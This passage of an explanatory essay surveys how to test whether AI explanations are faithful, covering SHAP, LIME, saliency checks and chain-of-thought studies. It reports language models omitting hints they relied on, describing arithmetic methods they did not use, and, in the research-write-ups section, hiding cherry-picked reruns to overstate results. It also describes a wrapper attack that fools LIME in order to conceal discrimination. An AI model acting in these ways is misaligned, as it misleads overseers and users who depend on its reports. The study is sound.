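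The choice can change the answer. Suppose a model uses only annual salary, and gives a score of 1 to applicants who earn over 36,000 a year and 0 to everyone else. The file also contains the monthly salary, which is over 3,000 for exactly the same people. Half of all applicants earn that much, so the base value is 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to divide between the two salary figures for a high earner. Under the original definition, each figure gets 0.25, because either is enough to predict the score. If the analyst assumes independence, the annual salary gets 0.5 and the monthly salary gets 0. Only the second calculation shows which figure the model uses, yet people may call either set of numbers SHAP values. However, assuming independence means that the software runs the model on applicants who can't exist, such as someone who earns 50,000 a year and 1,000 a month, and the model's scores for such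 people may be arbitrary.

### Equal scores from different models

Two models that work differently can give identical attributions, even when everybody agrees on how to calculate them. For example, one model might flag patients for a further test only if they have both fever and cough, while another flags patients who have at least one of the two.

| What the patient has | Score if the model needs both | Score if the model needs either |
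|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Fever only | 0 | 1 |
| Cough only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

A patient has both symptoms, so both models flag her. Each symptom's score is the average of what it adds across the two orders in which the symptoms can be revealed. In the model that needs both symptoms, fever adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes after cough, so it scores 0.5. In the model that needs either symptom, fever adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes after cough, so it again scores 0.5. Cough also scores 0.5 in both models. If LIME weighs the four rows equally, it too gives both symptoms a coefficient of 0.5 in both models, though its linear formula is off by 0.25 on every row, which should at least warn the user.

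The doctor then discovers that the thermometer was faulty and the patient has no fever. The model that needs both symptoms no longer flags the patient, but the other model still does. The attributions were correct, but she could not have predicted this difference from them. Shapley values divide a total among the symptoms and don't show what would happen if one symptom were removed.

### Randomisation tests

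An obvious way to test an explanation is to damage the model and see whether the explanation changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this for several popular methods of making heat maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one test, they replaced a trained image classifier's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, until nothing of the training was left. A heat map that depends on what the model has learned should change a great deal.

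Adebayo and colleagues found that the heat maps of two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, did not change however much of the model they randomised. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without using any trained model. Plain gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the score, passed the test, and so did GradCAM. With Integrated Gradients, another common method, the outline of a bird stayed visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers. But the correlation between the old and new maps, counting positive and negative contributions separately, dropped to zero almost at once, which someone looking only at the pictures would have missed.

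In the other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new model until it matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels. The model could only do this by memorising them, and it did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the handwritten digit as relevant, as a sensible explanation of a model trained on the correct labels might. Adebayo and colleagues point out that if an explanation stays the same after someone assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random, it never explained the relation between scans and diagnoses.

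A method that fails this kind of test badly is hard to justify for that use, but passing is weaker evidence in its favour. Software that used the model's parameters to generate random speckles would pass the parameter test, because its maps would change whenever the parameters did, yet the maps would be worthless. Researchers sometimes conclude too much from a pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces an image classifier designed to produce its own heat maps, and repeats the layer-by-layer randomisation on them. The maps changed considerably, and the paper concludes that the marked regions are "indeed what the model sees". The result supports only the weaker claim that the maps depend on the parameters.

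A faithful explanation method may still fail the parameter test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the result depends on the images. If every image contains one object on an empty background, faithful maps of very different models may all mark that object, because there is nothing else to mark. The researchers therefore put several objects in each image and trained separate models to label different ones, such as the shape or the digit, so they knew which object a faithful map should mark. Guided Backpropagation marked the right object, and its maps differed from those of an untrained model, so it passed this version of the test. Because the images matter, a test on birds and digits can't show whether a method is faithful on chest X-rays. A hospital should ask the supplier to run the same test on the model it supplies, ideally with a feature planted in the images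 so that the right answer is known.

### Deletion tests, and how to cheat them

Another kind of test removes whatever the explanation marks as important. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report for the US standards agency NIST, describes several versions. In one, Samek and colleagues deleted pixels in the order of importance given by a heat map and measured how much the classification score changed. If the heat map is faithful, the score should fall faster than it would if they deleted pixels at random.

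But an X-ray with hundreds of missing pixels is unlike anything in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone. Hooker and colleagues therefore deleted the important pixels from the images, retrained the model on what was left, and measured how much accuracy it lost. Retraining avoids the problem of unfamiliar images, but it produces a different model, which may use pixels that the original ignored. Deletion can also mislead when either of two features is enough for the prediction. In the model that needs either fever or cough, removing fever changes nothing when a patient has both, so a tester who removes one symptom at a time would conclude that neither matters.

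A dishonest developer can exploit the artificial inputs. Phillips and colleagues describe an attack by Slack and colleagues, who wrapped a classifier in a second program that detects the altered copies LIME uses. A lender could build a system that discriminates against women on real applications but switches to a harmless rule whenever an application looks artificial. LIME's explanation would then show that gender hardly affects the scores, which is true of the copies but not of real applications. An auditor who suspects this should change one field at a time in realistic applications and insist on testing the system that the lender actually runs.

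### When explanations disagree

Data scientists often try several explanation methods on the same result. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies, 21 of whom had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another. This person said that the model could be trusted given the first explanation but not the second. That reasoning makes sense for judging the model if we know which explanation is faithful, but not for choosing between the explanations, because a faithful explanation of a bad model should look wrong.

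Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. Their measures included the share of top features that two explanations have in common and the correlation between their rankings. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data from 4,937 defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, so features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. On news articles, most pairs placed fewer than one in ten of the top words in the same position. On photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored patches or single pixels. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and a version of SHAP, which score patches, compared with 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score pixels.

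In another study, 13 academics and 12 people from industry saw pairs of explanations for the same prediction and said which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. When a disagreement involved the version of SHAP in the study, they chose its explanation 66.7% of the time.

Some of these disagreements arise because the methods measure different things. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to the input, whereas Integrated Gradients divides up the difference in score between this input and a baseline such as a black image. Both can be correct for the same model and still rank the pixels differently. In *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) argue that explanations are almost never unique, and that popular methods rest on different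 assumptions about what an explanation is. They warn that comparing methods across these assumptions may be meaningless. I think that is too pessimistic for most practical purposes. Once the doctor has asked a definite question, such as whether the score would drop without the metal marker, testing the model gives one answer, and people can compare every method with it.

Two explanation methods can agree because they share an error, which can happen when both rely on the same sort of altered copies of the input. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different explanation methods agree more, with the developer deciding how much weight agreement gets. This could be worth doing if the resulting model is simpler to describe. But a developer who has trained for agreement can no longer count it as independent evidence that the explanations are faithful.

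### What attributions cannot tell anyone

An applicant who sees that her salary contributed +0.20 to her score can't generally infer that a higher salary would raise it further, though she will probably think it would. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this limit applies to a large class of methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

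Suppose salary is the only feature. The applicant earns 40,000 and the model scores her at 0.50, while the baseline is someone who earns 20,000 and scores 0.30. If attributions must add up to the difference from the baseline, her salary gets 0.20. Two models could agree on both of these scores, yet one could give 0.55 at a salary of 45,000 and the other 0.45. The attribution is 0.20 in both models because it depends only on the scores at 20,000 and 40,000, so it can't show how the score changes near 40,000, which is what she asked.

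The theorem extends this to models with many features. It covers every method that is *complete* and *linear*:

- A complete method gives attributions that add up to the model's score minus its average score over the baseline.
- A linear method, applied to a model that is just a sum of separate functions of each feature, gives each feature the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

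Bilodeau and colleagues also assume that the feature can vary continuously around the input and that the baseline includes values outside the range the question is about. The class of possible models must be rich enough to contain many functions made of straight segments, which is true of neural networks of reasonable size. They show that, under these assumptions, infinitely many pairs of models have the same attributions but differ as much as one likes in their behaviour near the input.

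This is why a reader can't count on doing better than a guess. Suppose she answers "falling" with probability h when she sees 0.20. She is then right with probability h if the score is falling and 1 − h if it is rising. These probabilities add up to 1 whatever rule she uses, just as they would if she ignored the attribution and tossed a coin.

The theorem is a worst-case result because it requires a rule to work for every model in the class, and training may rarely produce the models on which a rule fails. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, in theory for a family of polynomials and in experiments on eight standard datasets. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, for which most attribution methods work well. It also doesn't show that SHAP values are wrong, but people draw conclusions from them that don't follow, even in published research. Bilodeau and colleagues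 cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on the overall hazard ratio for survival.

Their remedy is to test the model directly. Someone who wants to know how the model responds to a higher salary should enter a higher salary and look at the score, many times if the question is complicated. The applicant usually can't do this herself, so the lender would have to do it for her or give her a way to try.

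A more recent theorem, in *The Attribution Impossibility (2026)*, shows that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are strongly correlated. A computer has checked the proof. "Complete" here means that the ranking puts one feature above the other in every pair, not that the scores add up. The proof relies only on the *Rashomon property*, which is that equally good models can rank the same two features in opposite orders. Suppose a lender trains its model twice and gets two equally accurate versions, one relying more on salary and the other on tax paid. A faithful ranking has to put salary first for one version and tax paid first for the other, but a stable ranking must be the same for both, and a complete ranking can't tie the two features.

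The imbalance in credit depends on the type of model. For gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, the paper derives a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between the two features' attributions, where ρ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, this formula gives one feature about five times as much credit as its near-duplicate, although experiments led to a corrected formula with an extra factor. The ratio is infinite for the lasso, which tends to keep one of two similar features and drop the other.

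The theorem does not undermine an applicant's explanation as long as the lender keeps the same model. A letter that puts her salary first may be entirely true of the model that refused her, though next month's retrained model may rank tax first. The paper proposes instead using an ensemble, meaning several models trained for the same task. It proves that, among ensemble methods, one called DASH is Pareto-optimal, so no other can improve on it in one respect without doing worse in another. But a ranking for an ensemble does not adequately explain a refusal by a single model.

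### Explanations that come with a proof

Joao Marques-Silva and colleagues have developed explanations that avoid scores altogether. They look for a set of features that is sufficient for the result: every possible input that has the same values for those features must get the same result, whatever values the other features take. In symbols, for an input x with result c, a set S is sufficient if

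for every input y: if yᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S, then f(y) = c

The set S must also be minimal, so that dropping any feature would break the guarantee. To find such a set, a program translates the model into logical constraints and searches for a counterexample, an input that matches the original input on the features in S but gets a different result. If the program proves that no counterexample exists, S is sufficient.

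Minimal sufficient sets distinguish the two models that Shapley values could not. For the patient with fever and cough, the model that needs both symptoms has one such set, containing both. The other model has two, fever alone and cough alone, so the doctor with the faulty thermometer can see that it would still flag the patient based on the cough. Marques-Silva and colleagues have constructed small classifiers in which a feature that appears in no minimal sufficient set gets a larger Shapley value than a feature that does appear in one. They regard this as a serious defect of SHAP.

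Finding a set with this guarantee takes a lot of computation and becomes much harder as models grow. For an image, the smallest sufficient set may contain so many pixels that it explains nothing to a person. The guarantee also has to hold for every possible input, including descriptions of people who could never exist, so the set may contain features that make no difference for any real applicant.

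The proof also doesn't make the result more likely to be correct. Suppose a program proves that the metal marker on one ward's X-rays is enough for the model to output "diseased", whatever the lungs look like. The explanation is completely faithful to the model, but the doctor should disregard the model's result for that ward. The program has proved only how the model f behaves, which doesn't establish whether the patient has the disease.

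### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that for serious decisions people should stop explaining black boxes and instead use readable models, such as short lists of rules or scoring sheets. Her main argument is that a separate explanation must be wrong about the model for some inputs, and the recipient can't tell which. If the explanation matched the model perfectly, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. Ribeiro and colleagues similarly concede that an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model.

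Rudin also denies that readable models have to be less accurate. For example, she describes a list of three rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, that predicts re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS does. Phillips and colleagues report that some sources see a trade-off between accuracy and readability and that Rudin says there is none in many cases, but they don't settle the dispute. Krishna and colleagues say that deep neural networks often achieve higher accuracy than simpler models. The difference between kinds of data helps reconcile these positions. A rule about age or number of offences can be short because both already mean something to people. A single pixel doesn't, so a readable model for X-rays needs some way of getting from pixels to things like opacities, and people usually can't read that part.

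Her argument about faithfulness is strong against explanations that stand in for the whole model, such as a simple formula meant to predict all its results. It is weaker against modest claims, such as "Covering this patch lowers the score from 0.93 to 0.41." That claim leaves out nearly everything about the model, but it is true, and anyone with access to the model can check it.

Mattioli and colleagues note that a complete explanation of even an accurate interpretable model would usually be too much for a person to understand. Phillips and colleagues describe an experiment in which people predicted a model's output better when they saw less of its workings, perhaps because the full version overloaded them. Still, for a decision on bail or a loan, where the features are few and meaningful, I find Rudin's case persuasive. Nobody has to test whether an explanation matches the model, and a defendant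 who has the three rules can apply them himself, though he can't tell from reading them whether they are right about him.

### The ISO and NIST criteria

Official documents turn some of these ideas into criteria. The ISO/IEC report of 2020, in the text that the Bureau of Indian Standards reprinted, lists three aspects of the quality of an explanation, and ISO/IEC defined another in its 2025 specification:

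- *Continuity*: the explanations for two nearly identical inputs should be nearly the same.
- *Consistency*: if someone changes the model so that a feature contributes more, its importance score should not go down.
- *Selectivity*: removing the feature or features with the highest scores should change the result sharply.
- *Behavioural accuracy*: the results that people would expect from the explanation should match the results that the system actually gives.

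None of these criteria is a sure test of faithfulness. If a lender's model treats everyone under 25 differently, faithful explanations for applicants aged 24 and 25 should differ a lot, so they would score poorly on continuity. Shapley values satisfy consistency, by Lundberg and Lee's theorem. But in the model that needs only one of the two symptoms, fever or cough, their scores would fail on selectivity unless the tester removed both symptoms at once.

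Behavioural accuracy is probably the most useful of the four, because it yields a simple percentage. People read the explanation, predict what the system will answer for 100 new X-rays, and are scored on how many they get right. A false explanation can still score well. If the metal marker and opacities nearly always occur together on the test X-rays, people told that "the model looks for opacities" will predict most of its answers correctly even though the model uses the marker. Phillips and colleagues cite Lakkaraju and Bastani for the same warning, that an explanation can reproduce a model's predictions and still mislead its users. The test should therefore include X-rays with a marker and no opacity, and X-rays with an opacity and no marker.

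Phillips and colleagues distinguish explanation accuracy, their term for faithfulness, from decision accuracy, which is whether the output is correct. A system can have either one without the other.

An explanation can be true of a model whose answers are mostly wrong. Suppose an engineer reverses the X-ray system's output, so that it reports 1 − s wherever it used to report s. If it was right about 94% of patients before, it is now right about 6%. Every Shapley value keeps its size and changes its sign. Covering the red patch moves the score by the same amount in the opposite direction, and randomising the parameters disrupts the heat map just as much as before. The features that were sufficient for "diseased" are now sufficient for "healthy", and the proof is equally valid. People who receive the new explanations can predict the system's answers as well as they could before. The system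 would get the same results on all of these tests, because they compare its explanations with its own behaviour and don't use the patients' true diagnoses. The tests that retrain the model do need labels, but they would run in the same way even if the radiologists had got every label wrong.

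## Check the reasons a language model gives

A language model such as ChatGPT or Claude can write out reasons for its answers. If a nurse asks one for a child's dose of a medicine, it will usually give the number along with a few lines of working, which are its stated reasoning. An analyst makes a heat map by studying a model from outside, but the model produces its stated reasoning itself, in the same way it produces the answer. Because the reasoning is in plain English, readers can easily take it for a record of how the model reached the answer.

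Language models produce text in small pieces, each a word or part of a word, and calculate each piece from the prompt (the text they receive) and everything they have written so far. If a model writes out its reasoning before its answer, that reasoning, called a chain of thought, is therefore part of the input for the answer. Many current models write a long chain, or reasoning trace, and then a separate answer for the user. Reasons that a model adds after its answer can't have influenced that answer. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the related point that if a system does not use a chain of thought for its reasoning, any chain that people get out of it plays no role in how it works.

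Users often don't see the model's reasoning trace. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) note in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that software may hide the trace, replace it with a summary by a smaller model, or show only labels such as "analysing". Before relying on stated reasoning, it helps to know whether it is the trace itself or a summary.

### Faithful reasons and sound reasons

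Like a heat map, stated reasoning may or may not be faithful to the model. It is also an argument, which is sound if its premises are true and each step follows from the earlier ones. Suppose a child weighs 18 kg and the guideline dose is 15 mg per kilogram, so the right dose is 270 mg. The prompt includes the child's file, which may contain an old note listing a dose.

| | Sound | Unsound |
|---|---|---|
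| **Faithful** | The model multiplies 18 by 15 and writes "18 × 15 = 270". | The file gives the weight as 40 lb. The model treats this as 40 kg and writes "40 × 15 = 600". |
| **Unfaithful** | The model copies 270 from the old note and writes "18 × 15 = 270". | The model copies 600 from a mistaken note and writes "18 × 15 = 600". |

The text is the same in both sound cases. If the nurse has weighed the child and looked up the guideline, she can confirm the dose with a calculator, even if the model copied it. But a model that copies doses could get the next child's wrong, because his old note may date from when he was much lighter.

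When the model mixes up pounds and kilograms, its working accurately shows the mistake, so the nurse can see the 40 and work out what went wrong. When the model copies 600 from the note, she can see that the multiplication is wrong, but she can't tell from the working that the number came from the note. She can judge whether the working is sound by using the text and some facts about the child and the drug, but somebody has to experiment on the model to find out whether it is faithful.

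### Hint experiments

In the most common experiment, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. They keep the cases where the model switches to that answer and check whether its stated reasoning mentions the hint.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) did this with 12 reasoning models whose parameters are public, the newest from early 2026. He used 498 questions, from general knowledge to graduate-level science, and every hint pointed to a wrong answer. The hints included a Stanford professor's opinion, the model's own supposed answer from an earlier conversation, a tag containing the answer key, the answer that an automatic grader expected, and an answer obtained through unauthorised access. With these five hints, the models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, about a third of the runs.

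Young had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether each text showed that the answer depended on the hint. It judged that 69.7% did. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also varied with the hint, at 79.4% for the unauthorised access, 53.9% for the professor and 35.5% for the supposed earlier answer. Larger models did not do noticeably better than smaller ones, but the newer of the two DeepSeek models did better than the older one, as did the newer of the two Qwen models.

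The final answers mentioned the hint much less often than the traces did. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5% of the traces mentioned it, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that the models suppress what they have recognised. A keyword count can't establish that, because a short answer leaves out most of what is in a long trace. Whatever the reason for the omission, a doctor who sees only the answer misses the information.

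These percentages depend heavily on the judge. Young also used a second method, which accepted any text with a telltale phrase and sent the rest to a panel of three models. The overall rate was 82.6% by this method, and the rate for the professor hint was 97.3%, compared with 53.9% when Claude was the judge. Some of the switches may also have had nothing to do with the hint, since adding any sentence to a prompt can change a close decision. Repeating the questions with an irrelevant sentence instead of the hint would show roughly how many switches were unrelated to it.

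The earlier studies found lower rates. Chen and colleagues (2025), whose six types of hint Young adapted, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 with prompts in which the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models often picked the favoured position and that accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers and never mentioned the position.

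These figures come from studies with different methods, so they don't show steady progress from 2023 to 2026. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice the rate Chen and colleagues found for a model of the same name. He attributes the difference to his more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Chua and Evans found a rate of 59% for DeepSeek-R1. Cornish and Rogers gave it 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A supplier who quotes a single faithfulness rate should therefore also provide the hints and the rule used to judge whether the model acknowledged them.

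A doctor can run a small version of the experiment herself. If a referral letter suggests pneumonia and the model gives that diagnosis, she can delete the suggestion and ask again several times, in case the answers vary. If the diagnosis regularly changes, it depended on the suggestion, whatever reasons the model gave.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Researchers can sometimes look inside the model instead, but this is hard. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes billions of computations behind every word a model writes, and says that the developers don't understand how their models do most of what they do. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), traces some of these computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model.

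One of their cases was the sum 36 + 59. According to TechSpot, one part of the model added rough values, roughly 40 plus 60, and arrived at about 92. Another part used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that the answer ends in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer.

When somebody asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method that children learn at school: add 6 and 9, write down the 5, carry the 1, and add the tens. This is a sound way to show that the answer is 95, and anyone can check it, but the model reached the answer differently. Barez and colleagues class this sort of text as "lossy, not false" because it leaves out the shortcuts. That seems generous for this example, because the model described carrying the 1, which it did not do.

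Lindsey and colleagues also traced how the model worked on a trigonometry problem that came with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation in several steps that ended in 4. One step gave a cosine as 0.8, and the tracing showed that the model had worked backwards from the hint and picked 0.8 because 5 × 0.8 = 4. A reader who checked that step would have found it wrong, but most readers probably wouldn't check a cosine.

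Barez and colleagues think that the design of language models makes such gaps likely. A model can work out an answer in several ways at once, but its text can only describe them one after another. Asked for 24 ÷ 3, it may simultaneously recall the fact, recognise a multiple of 8 and do the division. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for this comes mainly from smaller models.

Parallel routes also complicate a popular test, in which researchers delete a written step and check whether the answer changes. If a model has written "144 = 12 × 12" on the way to √144 = 12, researchers can delete that line and still get 12. The line may still have played a part in the original answer, because the model may have used another route once it was gone. Similarly, removing a patient's fever from the input proves little when a cough is enough for the model to flag her.

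### What a missing hint proves

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint experiments count incomplete texts as unfaithful. Any readable account of millions of calculations has to leave things out. A text may correctly report some of the steps behind an answer without mentioning the professor who prompted them.

They repeated the hint experiment with three small models, and at least 80% of the models' reasoning texts did not mention the hint. They then replaced the reasoning in these cases with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning must have affected it. The answer changed in more than 20% of these cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one setting. In a follow-up with larger models, the highest figure was 72%.

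They also measured how much of the hint's effect passed through the written reasoning. Let x be the question, xₕ the question with the hint, c the reasoning that the model writes for the plain question, and cₕ the reasoning that it writes after seeing the hint. If p is the probability that the model gives the hinted answer, then

direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

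Suppose the model gives the hinted answer with probability 0.10 when it is given the plain question and reasoning written without the hint. Adding the hint but keeping that reasoning raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.30, so the direct effect is 0.20. Keeping the plain question but using reasoning written with the hint raises it from 0.10 to 0.45, so the indirect effect is 0.35. In this example, the hint affects the answer more through the reasoning than directly, even though the reasoning doesn't mention the hint.

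In the actual experiment with the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on every dataset. When the hint was a tag containing the answer, the direct effect was generally larger. Zaman and Srivastava think this kind of hint encourages the model to take the answer and rationalise it afterwards.

This is good evidence that stated reasoning often affects the model's answer, but weaker evidence that it adequately explains the answer. A one-sided argument for an answer tends to push the model towards that answer, whatever led the model to write the argument. Even the trigonometry derivation with its invented 0.8 might pass the test, because a model given those steps without the hint would probably also answer 4. The steps would be a cause of the answer, but the reader would still not know that the hint had led the model to write them.

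Zaman and Srivastava also generated 16 explanations for each question. The chance that at least one mentioned the professor rose to nearly 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. When the hint was the tag, extra attempts made little difference for the small models. The researchers conclude that many of the explanations that omitted the hint were merely incomplete. But a patient's doctor usually gets only one explanation, and the hint it omits may be the fact that would have changed her mind.

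Their automatic judge was also poor. Only 36% of the texts it counted as mentioning the hint did so, and it found only 31% of the texts that did. They repeated the dots test and one other test on texts without any of the hint's words, and their conclusions held. They claim that leaving out a hint doesn't by itself prove a chain of thought unfaithful, not that all chains of thought are faithful.

### Right answers with wrong steps

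Readers who can't test faithfulness can still check whether the argument is sound. A correct final answer doesn't prove that it is. Barez and colleagues describe a model calculating the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with sides of 5 and 12 cm. It wrongly calculated the third side as 16 cm, but a few lines later used "the hypotenuse length of 13". It gave the correct perimeter of 30 cm, although a third side of 16 cm would have made it 33 cm.

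Arcuschin and colleagues, who documented such silent corrections, found a similar problem on questions from the Putnam, a hard mathematics competition for university students. Models occasionally made nonsensical simplifications or leaps and still produced the correct solution, so marking only the final answers would have missed these errors. In mathematics, people can avoid the problem by having a computer check every step of a proof, but most medical and legal arguments aren't written in a form that a computer can check this way.

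If a step in the model's argument is wrong, the answer may still be right, but the argument gives no reason to believe it. The reader then has to rely on the model's track record or check the case itself. Checking is easy for the triangle, because the reader can redo the sum. If a model recommends a treatment and one of its steps is false, the doctor should no longer count the reasoning in the recommendation's favour.

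Valid steps matter less to a model's performance than one might expect. In research that Barez and colleagues cite, models trained on random or corrupted steps did about as well as those trained on correct ones. Pfau and colleagues found that writing meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, before answering let some models solve problems they had previously failed. Part of the benefit of writing more text seems to come from the extra computation, whatever the text contains.

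Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, found that language models can succeed at a task while giving a wrong explanation, or fail while giving a correct one. He had language models choose settings for a compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, and for training a model. He counted an explanation as correct, or grounded, if the cause it gave matched the changes he could measure. The explanations were coherent in both tasks. But in the task where the language models could observe little of what determined the outcome, the rate of successful actions was 31 percentage points higher than the rate of correct explanations. In the task where they could observe more, the rate of correct explanations was 30 points higher.

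The sizes of these gaps are uncertain because there were only two tasks. The combined swing was 61 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 33 to 91, and Chacón Sartori says nobody has yet established whether it extends to other fields. The result is still a useful warning that an engineer has to try a remedy to judge it, however fluent the diagnosis, and that a remedy's success is not evidence for the diagnosis.

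### Research write-ups that leave things out

An argument can also mislead even when every sentence in it is true. Owen and Bye (2026) found this in longer texts, the reports that AI models write about their own research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, they asked Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a new training method. Each model had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time. They compared the results with a recent method by human researchers, which neither model had seen.

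Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable's achieved no improvement. The write-ups made both methods look better than that. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would sometimes produce a higher score. Suppose a useless method scores 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point between runs. The best of 20 runs will score about 51.9 on average. Reporting only that score would be accurate, but readers would wrongly attribute the extra 1.9 points to the method unless they knew about the other 19 runs.

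Sol's write-up left out the reruns, and Fable's mentioned them only in passing, for some of the measures. In the transcripts of the work, Fable had described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model in training). Both write-ups explained at length how the new methods worked, although the methods did little. The write-ups also barely acknowledged the existing work that the models had based the methods on. Owen and Bye conclude that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue" but omitted that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both. They leave open whether the models were cheating on purpose or confused.

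A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher in a further test, but it had probably learned about the human method in training. It rebuilt part of that method without mentioning it, and searched the code for the method's abbreviation. These results come from only one research task, so they don't show how often models' reports are misleading in general. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* covers a larger sample, in which researchers found integrity defects in 114 of 135 AI-generated papers (84%).

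Other AI systems have become good at finding errors in papers. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested how many known errors AI systems could detect in studies that evaluate public policies. In July 2026, the best reasoning model found 99% in a test with single errors. The first reasoning models, 18 months earlier, had found about 30%. A reader without the time to check a long argument can reasonably have such a system look for faulty steps. But if a write-up leaves out 19 failed runs, a checker that sees only the write-up may find nothing wrong, so it also needs the code and the records of the experiments.

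### When the model has to write the steps

The dispute about chains of thought is partly about which tasks people have in mind. A model can add two small numbers without writing anything down, so it can calculate the sum one way and describe another. A long multiplication may be too much for it to do without writing. If it has to write out the partial products and then add them up, the written numbers are part of the calculation. Barez and colleagues report this as the view of several researchers, including Emmons and colleagues (2025), and agree that the text has a real causal role in some hard tasks. They want people to judge faithfulness task by task.

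A simple test is to stop the model from writing out its steps and see how often it still gets the right answer. If accuracy drops from 90% to 5%, the model needs to write something before it answers. But it may not depend on what the steps say, since writing rows of dots can sometimes help too, so testers should also alter a step. For example, they can change a partial product from 4,200 to 4,300 and check whether the final answer goes up by 100. Barez and colleagues warn that a model may behave unpredictably with text it would never have written, so a single altered step isn't conclusive.

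Tasks that force a model to write out its steps are often hard for the reader too. The nurse can check a dose in seconds, but not a 40-page legal analysis. Even necessary steps can leave out something important. A model may actually do a long calculation in writing without mentioning that it chose the formula because of a suggestion elsewhere in the prompt.

Barez and colleagues think people can keep using chains of thought, but argue that nobody should treat one as a sufficient explanation without further tests. They believe that many researchers do. They used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on the technique, and found that 217, including 14 of the 35 medical papers, had methods or safety arguments that depended on the text being faithful. They also answer the objection that people rationalise too, saying that a human expert in a serious case usually has to face questions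 and produce documents, whereas users often accept a model's reasons without such examination.

They require a faithful explanation to be sound, which is awkward because they also accept that a model can reason incorrectly. By that standard, "40 × 15 = 600" would not be faithful even if it were exactly how the model got the dose. Separating faithfulness from soundness is more useful to a reader, because an accurate report of bad reasoning is a good reason to reject the result.

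Lack and colleagues go further and want to discourage asking models for user-facing reasons at all. They follow London's comparison with drugs and would rather have doctors rely on clinical studies. They point out that people may still accept a wrong output even when its explanation is faithful. They also worry that reasons make people defer to the system, which trials with real users would need to test. Even a faithful explanation, they add, can't replace a doctor's judgement, which draws on more than one source of information.

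They are right that stated reasoning can't replace such studies. But their advice would also remove arguments that readers can check. Without the line of working, the nurse would see only "600 mg" and would have to notice that the dose was too high without seeing the mixed-up units.

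## Ask whether the model's reasons are good reasons

A doctor can know exactly why a program gave a piece of advice and still not know whether the reason is a good one. Researchers met this problem in the 1970s with MYCIN, a program that helped doctors choose antibiotics. Doctors and programmers wrote MYCIN's rules by hand instead of training it on data. When a user asked for an explanation, the program printed the rules it had used, so researchers knew the explanations were faithful without running experiments.

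### MYCIN's missing reasons

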